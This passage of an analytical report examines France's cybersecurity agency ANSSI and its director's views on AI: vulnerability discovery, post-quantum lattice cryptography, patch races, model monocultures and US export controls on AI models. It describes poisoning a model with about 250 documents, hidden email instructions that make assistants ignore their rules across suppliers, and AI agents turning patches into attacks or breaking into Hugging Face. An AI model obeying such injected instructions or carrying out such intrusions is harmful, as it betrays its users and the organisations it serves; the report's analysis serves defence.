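The assessment was weakest on AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. ANSSI considered most available models too unstable and limited to find unknown flaws quickly and in large numbers. It relied partly on tests from July 2025, in which only three of about fifty models produced a working attack program, after many hours. It also noted signs of rapid progress, including XBOW, an AI system that had submitted hundreds of vulnerabilities to companies' reward programmes. Two months after the assessment, Anthropic announced Mythos, which made ANSSI's judgement of the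 models out of date.

ANSSI also reported that, according to research by two British institutes, about 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison a model, however much other data its developers used. Planting the documents may therefore be easier than the agency had suggested at the Paris summit. However, an attacker who wants the cameras in one warehouse to ignore one colour of clothing still has to reach that system's training data and produce exactly that error.

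### Lattices and the 2030 deadline

By the end of 2026 AI was also affecting cryptography, which protects almost everything else ANSSI defends. On 1 December Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical basis of the main encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. In an opinion issued three days later, ANSSI found no immediate practical effect and urged organisations to continue their migration to post-quantum encryption.

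A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the cryptography in use today. In its activity report, ANSSI puts the arrival of such a machine between 2035 and 2040. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but extended to hundreds of dimensions. Anyone can find the grid point nearest to a pencil mark on graph paper, but nobody knows a practical way to find the nearest point in hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described awkwardly. The owner of the secret key has extra information that makes the problem easy.

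Lattices used in cryptography may be structured or unstructured. Describing an unstructured lattice might take a table of 500 rows and 500 columns, or 250,000 numbers. In a structured lattice, each row might be a shifted copy of the one above, so the first 500 numbers are enough. This structure makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. The American standards ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA use structured lattices. FrodoKEM, an international standard, uses unstructured ones, and its public keys are more than ten times larger than ML-KEM's.

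Anthropic's attack on structured lattices needs a quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. ANSSI compared this with the estimated 2²⁵⁶ electrons in the universe. If every electron were a computer that had performed 2²⁵⁶ operations, together they would have performed 2⁵¹², a negligible fraction of what the attack requires. For the key sizes in the American standards, the attack takes far more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew, so the standards are no easier to break in practice than they were in November.

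ANSSI still considered the result a theoretical advance, because the attack uses known mathematical tools in a new way and others may improve on it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers, had received the papers about two weeks before publication, and ANSSI largely shared its technical conclusions. Two weeks is enough time to work out the resources an attack requires, but not to learn how much other researchers or other AI models can improve it.

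The other papers support the view that unstructured lattice problems are hard to solve. This strengthens confidence in FrodoKEM, though it doesn't prove that nobody will ever break it. An organisation that can accept larger keys now has a better reason to choose FrodoKEM for its most sensitive data. ANSSI also encourages the adoption of standards that rest on different mathematical problems.

The agency's main precaution is hybrid encryption. Two computers agree on one secret with an established method and another with a post-quantum method, then combine them into a single key. An eavesdropper has to recover both secrets to read the messages. If a mathematician or an AI model breaks the post-quantum method, the established one still protects the messages against ordinary computers, and if a quantum computer arrives first, the post-quantum method still protects them. Hybrid encryption fails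 if both methods are broken, and an attacker who has stored old messages can wait for that. ANSSI therefore also recommends the highest available security settings and equipment whose cryptography its owners can replace during its lifetime.

Waiting for the mathematics to settle would be riskier. Researchers already know how a quantum computer would break today's public-key methods, whereas the new attack does not weaken the post-quantum standards in practice. ANSSI also expects the whole transition to take more than ten years, because organisations have to find every place they use cryptography and replace equipment as it wears out.

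ANSSI recommends that organisations migrate all sensitive systems to post-quantum protection by the end of 2030 and deploy no new system or product without it after that. Clubic, introducing its interview with Strubel in June 2026, reported a goal of full compliance by 2035. The dates are compatible if sensitive systems have to migrate by 2030 and the remaining older equipment by 2035. Strubel discussed this timetable in the interview, whereas the agency issued the December opinion in its own name.

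ANSSI can enforce part of the timetable through its own approvals. From 2027 it will require protection against quantum attacks in the most critical products submitted for its qualification, and from 2028 in the others. By October 2025 it had certified two products that use lattice-based cryptography. It has less control over the buyers. When it surveyed about fifty ministries and strategic companies for a study published in May 2025, many had not grasped the risks, and they lacked suitable products, money and staff.

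## What Strubel says about AI and cyberattacks

Strubel expects AI to make cyberattacks faster and more numerous, but he doesn't think it changes their nature. At the Assemblée nationale hearing of 13 May 2026, he told deputies that AI sped up trends already under way and was not a complete break with the past. He had discussed some of the same topics under oath on 30 April, before a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence. He discussed the subject again in October at the Assises de la cybersécurité, an industry conference in Monaco.

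He took the same middle position at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he complained of merchants of fear and merchants of dreams. His tone has become slightly more urgent. In April 2026 he spoke of an acceleration that AI "promises", and by October he was saying that AI complicated his agency's task.

### The race to patch

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the gateway that a company's staff use to connect from home, and reports it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer publishes a patch with a notice about the flaw, which also alerts attackers. They can compare the software before and after the patch to work out what the old version did wrong, then write a program that exploits it and scan the internet for gateways still running that version. Meanwhile, the company has to find out which of its machines are affected, check that the patch won't break anything, and install it when nobody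 needs the gateway.

AI can help attackers find flaws, compare software versions and write the attack program. It can also help the company, and Strubel said in April that everyone stood to gain from the acceleration. Correcting flaws remains the harder job, and much of the company's delay has little to do with technical skill. A hospital, for example, may have to wait weeks before it can switch off a machine to install a patch that an AI model wrote in minutes.

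At the April hearing, transcribed by the Assemblée nationale, Strubel said that the number of vulnerabilities published each year had grown by an average of 18 percent a year over five years, to 50,000. That implies about 22,000 five years earlier. Most of this growth came before AI models were good at finding flaws, which supports his view that AI is speeding up an existing trend. He said that attackers exploited a third of the flaws from the day of publication, and that the race to correct them was lost in advance. In May he said that attackers exploited about 30 percent within twenty-four hours.

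Taken literally, this would mean that attackers start exploiting some 15,000 new flaws a year within a day, or 41 every day. That is almost certainly too many, and Strubel probably applied the percentage to the wrong total. At the May hearing, the deputy Antoine Valentin gave a similar figure, but only for flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. He said 29 percent of those had been exploited by the day they were published. Attackers never use most published flaws. If they used 2,000 of the 50,000, Valentin's figure would give 580 flaws in the year, fewer than two a day.

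The mistake matters because no organisation can deal with 41 emergencies a day, but a competent team can deal with one or two if somebody tells it which flaws are urgent, as CERT-FR does in its alerts. Valentin's version also includes flaws that attackers exploited before publication. There was often no patch to install then, so working faster doesn't help a company against those flaws.

Strubel's conclusion that systems have to tolerate some open flaws for a time therefore holds despite his arithmetic. For the company with the gateway, this could mean asking for a second proof of identity at the next system, keeping the payroll and design files on separate networks, and being able to disconnect the gateway without stopping work. The danger is that managers take "tolerate" as permission to delay patches. The owners of the thousands of exposed French systems that still had flaws from 2023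 and 2024 had had a year or more to fix them, so the speed of AI doesn't explain why those flaws were still open.

Later evidence mostly supports the claim of acceleration. Saillofest (2026), in *L’IA fait changer d’échelle les menaces cyber*, reported that the time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use by attackers was nearly 70 times shorter in 2026 than in 2018. It also reported that criminals could spread through a compromised network in under thirty minutes. The comparison starts in 2018, well before attackers had useful language models, so AI can't explain all of the change.

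Google's findings in November were more direct. Its threat intelligence group found that attackers had used an AI system, running without human intervention, to turn security patches into working attacks, according to *L'ère des attaques autonomes est arrivée*. Skilled attackers have compared patched and unpatched software by hand for years. Automation lets them do this for every promising patch, including those for obscure products they would once have ignored.

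### One model in thousands of products

Strubel's second concern is the AI that organisations install themselves. He told the deputies in May that AI lacked the security guarantees of ordinary software, and that organisations were deploying it very quickly and on a large scale. If they all used the same models, they could create a monoculture whose weaknesses might become critical only later.

The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all. Strubel had used the same idea in April to talk about security software. He said buyers often chose products that the consultancy Gartner ranked highly because the choice felt safer for them personally. He described how a faulty update to the leading product paralysed millions of computers around the world just before the Paris Olympics, evidently referring to the CrowdStrike failure of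 July 2024. France suffered relatively little, in his view partly because it depended less on that product.

An AI monoculture could be harder to see. A bank, a town hall and an engineering firm might buy assistants from three different suppliers without knowing that all three run on the same model. An attacker who wants their documents can buy one of the assistants and try thousands of hidden instructions until one makes the model ignore its rules. The same instruction, hidden in an ordinary-looking email, may then work on the other two assistants without the attacker having to study either organisation first.

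If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the fault once for everybody. If suppliers have downloaded copies, each has to fix its own, and some will have adapted the model or gone out of business. Either way, the fix may be incomplete, because nobody can identify the few numbers, out of billions, that make a model obey a malicious email, whereas a programmer can often find the line of code that caused an ordinary flaw. Customers also need to know what they have bought. Strubel told the April committee that people get more information about a sausage they buy, which they can trace back to the pig, than about software.

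The argument is sound but incomplete. Strubel gave no example of such a failure in AI, and an organisation that uses three models must test each one and have people who understand all three. A small organisation may be safer with the most popular model, whose developer can afford a large security team, than with an unusual one that nobody has examined. Variety may also protect AI systems less than it protects ordinary software. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, by similar methods, so a trick that works on one sometimes works on another. Limits on what an assistant may read and do, which ANSSI has recommended since 2024, still help when every model has the same weakness.

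### Impossible attacks

In Monaco, Strubel said that AI was "a force multiplier" but would not make impossible attacks possible. The French publication Next reported the remark. *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), Le Fil IA's automated digest of the Next article, presents it as the consensus of the conference. Bertrand Le Piolot, head of cybersecurity at the betting company FDJ United, agreed that the methods weren't new but said they had become faster and more autonomous. General Patrick Touak, who heads the interior ministry's cyber command, was astonished at how quickly AI had multiplied attacks.

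An executive at the French company Glimps repeated the idea in stronger terms. In Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026), he says that with AI, attacks that often failed before succeed almost every time. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each. The whole attack then works about one time in nine. If AI raises the chance at each step to 98 percent, the attack works four times in five. The victim is much worse off, even though every step was already possible. But "almost every time" is a sales pitch, since Glimps sells software that detects attacks.

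Strubel's sentence is hard to test because "impossible" could mean impossible for the best human experts or only for a particular attacker. He may well be right about most attacks on computer networks if he meant that AI won't let anyone do what the best experts could never do. But he is wrong if he meant that it won't let attackers do what they couldn't do themselves.

Anthropic's Mythos is the obvious test of Strubel's claims. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the first version, Mythos Preview, shortly after Anthropic announced it in April. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and restricted it to roughly fifty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It also produced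 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated attack with 32 steps. CybelAngel, a security company, reports in *What does Claude Mythos Mean for Enterprise Cybersecurity?* that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how Mythos would perform against a well-monitored network.

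None of this refutes Strubel on the first reading. A person could have found the OpenBSD flaw, and a good team could carry out the 32 steps. But nobody found the flaw for 27 years, even though OpenBSD's developers are known for careful checking. On the second reading, the evidence is against him, because someone who could never have completed the simulated attack alone could now have a model attempt it and try again whenever it failed.

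The French reaction to Mythos was more alarmed than Strubel's public statements. In May, Campus Cyber (2026) wrote that the threat from offensive AI had until then been mainly virtual, and that after Mythos nobody would have the right to be surprised. It said AI was coming close to outperforming human experts and described a year's worth of testing done in three weeks. It compared the strain on security teams to the period just before a crisis, and gave organisations less than a month to tighten their cyber risk management. CIANum was calmer, and called AI "agnostic" because it helps defenders as well as attackers. At the May hearing, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, neither Strubel nor the deputies mentioned it by name.

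Campus Cyber and Strubel disagree less than they seem to. Doing a year's testing in three weeks is a seventeenfold increase in speed, which fits the term "force multiplier". They disagree about whether a large enough increase amounts to a break with the past. For defenders, it sometimes does. A small town can reasonably decide that no foreign intelligence service will spend six months studying its water pumps. That decision is out of date if a model can do the same work in an afternoon for a few hundred euros, even though the attack was always possible.

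A clear counterexample to Strubel's claim would be an attack that no human team, however large and patient, could have carried out. Cryptography is the most likely place to find one. No attacker can break an encryption method if doing so takes 2¹²⁸ operations, and faster computers alone wouldn't change that, since one a million times faster would still need as long as today's would need for 2¹⁰⁸. But a new mathematical idea could eliminate most of those operations. If an AI model found a practical way to read messages protected by a method that experts had failed to break for years, it would have made an impossible attack possible. Nothing AI discovers could count against the claim if it were enough to reply that mathematicians might eventually have had the same idea.

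Nobody could run the attack on structured lattices that ANSSI assessed in December, so it does not contradict Strubel's remark from two months earlier. But it does show an AI model contributing an idea as well as speed, in a field where one idea can be enough. His remark was partly a prediction, which now looks less likely to hold for cryptography than for attacks on networks.

A second candidate is an attack on so many targets at once that no state could find enough people to run it. Boero (2026), in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier*, asked six experts about this possibility after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The answer in his headline is that technically nothing prevents it. Nobody has seen such an attack, but an attacker who could carry out the government's whole planning scenario alone would be a bigger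 change than "force multiplier" suggests.

For most organisations, the practical advice is the same whichever reading is right. If AI mainly makes known attacks easier to carry out, known defences matter more than before. Clapaud (2026), in *Assises de la sécurité 2026*, drew a similar lesson from the year's data thefts and called for a return to fundamentals. Strubel's formula is useful when it persuades managers to turn on two-factor authentication instead of waiting for a new anti-AI product, but it does harm if all they take from it is that nothing has changed.

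### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nachez reports in *Anthropic forced to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order also applied to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. It apologised to them and objected that such a precedent could freeze the release of any new model. In *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Nachez called the order the first known use of export controls against a large language model. By November a successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available.

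Strubel had described this kind of event six weeks earlier. He told the April committee that foreign governments could use export controls to cut off digital services, a power often called a "kill switch". He said the risk was not theoretical, that others were already using such powers against France, and that encryption offered no protection. His foreword to the 2025 activity report, which ANSSI (2026) published in May, also lists a technological cut-off among the risks the agency must consider. He was right about the legal mechanism but didn't predict that the target would be an AI model.

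The government's reaction was partly mocking. In a reply recorded by the Assemblée nationale, economy minister Roland Lescure called the decision a thunderclap but thought it might backfire on Washington. He said American companies and Anthropic's own foreign employees had also lost access to the model. The French AI and Digital Council (CIANum) took the decision more seriously and warned against playing it down in *Dependence Day* (2026), a note published three days after the order.

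The full note from the French AI and Digital Council gives two earlier examples of American digital services being cut off. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has had no access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The council still thought a large and lasting cutoff of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely.

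Strubel asks what a foreign state could do to France, whatever its present intentions. He told the April committee that the United States was formally an ally and that he wasn't putting it on the same level as China. But a country that chooses technology for twenty or thirty years can't assume that its alliances will stay the same. The June order is good evidence for this approach, because an allied government issued it.

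Strubel prefers to examine each technology separately. At the May hearing he called digital self-sufficiency an illusion, unrealistic and counterproductive, and he also opposed excluding certain suppliers as a general rule. For cloud services, SecNumCloud lets a European company run foreign software if that company controls it. S3NS, operated by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology in this way. For 5G networks, the supplier has to work directly on the equipment, so Strubel concluded that France had to keep some suppliers out.

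By that test, the most advanced AI models look more like 5G than like the cloud. A European company can run Google's cloud software in its own data centres, but it can run Mythos 5 there only if Anthropic hands over the model, which an export order could forbid. A French ministry could protect its documents by hosting the rest of its assistant on a SecNumCloud service, but the assistant would still stop working if the developer cut off the model. The ministry could avoid this by downloading an open model, which nobody can switch off remotely. However, that model may be weaker, and the best open models are Chinese.

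AI also differs from 5G in a way that makes dependence less serious. Replacing a telephone network takes years, while a company can often change the model behind an assistant in days or weeks if it has planned for this and tested a second one. Losing access to a model does the most harm where no substitute is as good. This can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where a defender who loses the best tool for finding flaws may face an attacker who still has it.

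Strubel admitted in April that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. He had also said that SecNumCloud gave solid protection against a kill switch. The statements are compatible because a European operator can keep a service running when a foreign government orders its supplier to stop, but still needs that supplier's security updates. Without them, Strubel said, Europe's position would quickly become untenable. In the longer term, he wants an industrial policy that creates alternatives, partly through open-source software. He warned that European products would probably cost more and would rarely perform as well as those they replaced. He wants buyers to treat the extra cost as an investment, but ANSSI won't lower its security standards to help French or European suppliers win the business. He compared this to aviation, where some officials check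 that Airbus and Boeing aircraft are safe and others promote Airbus.
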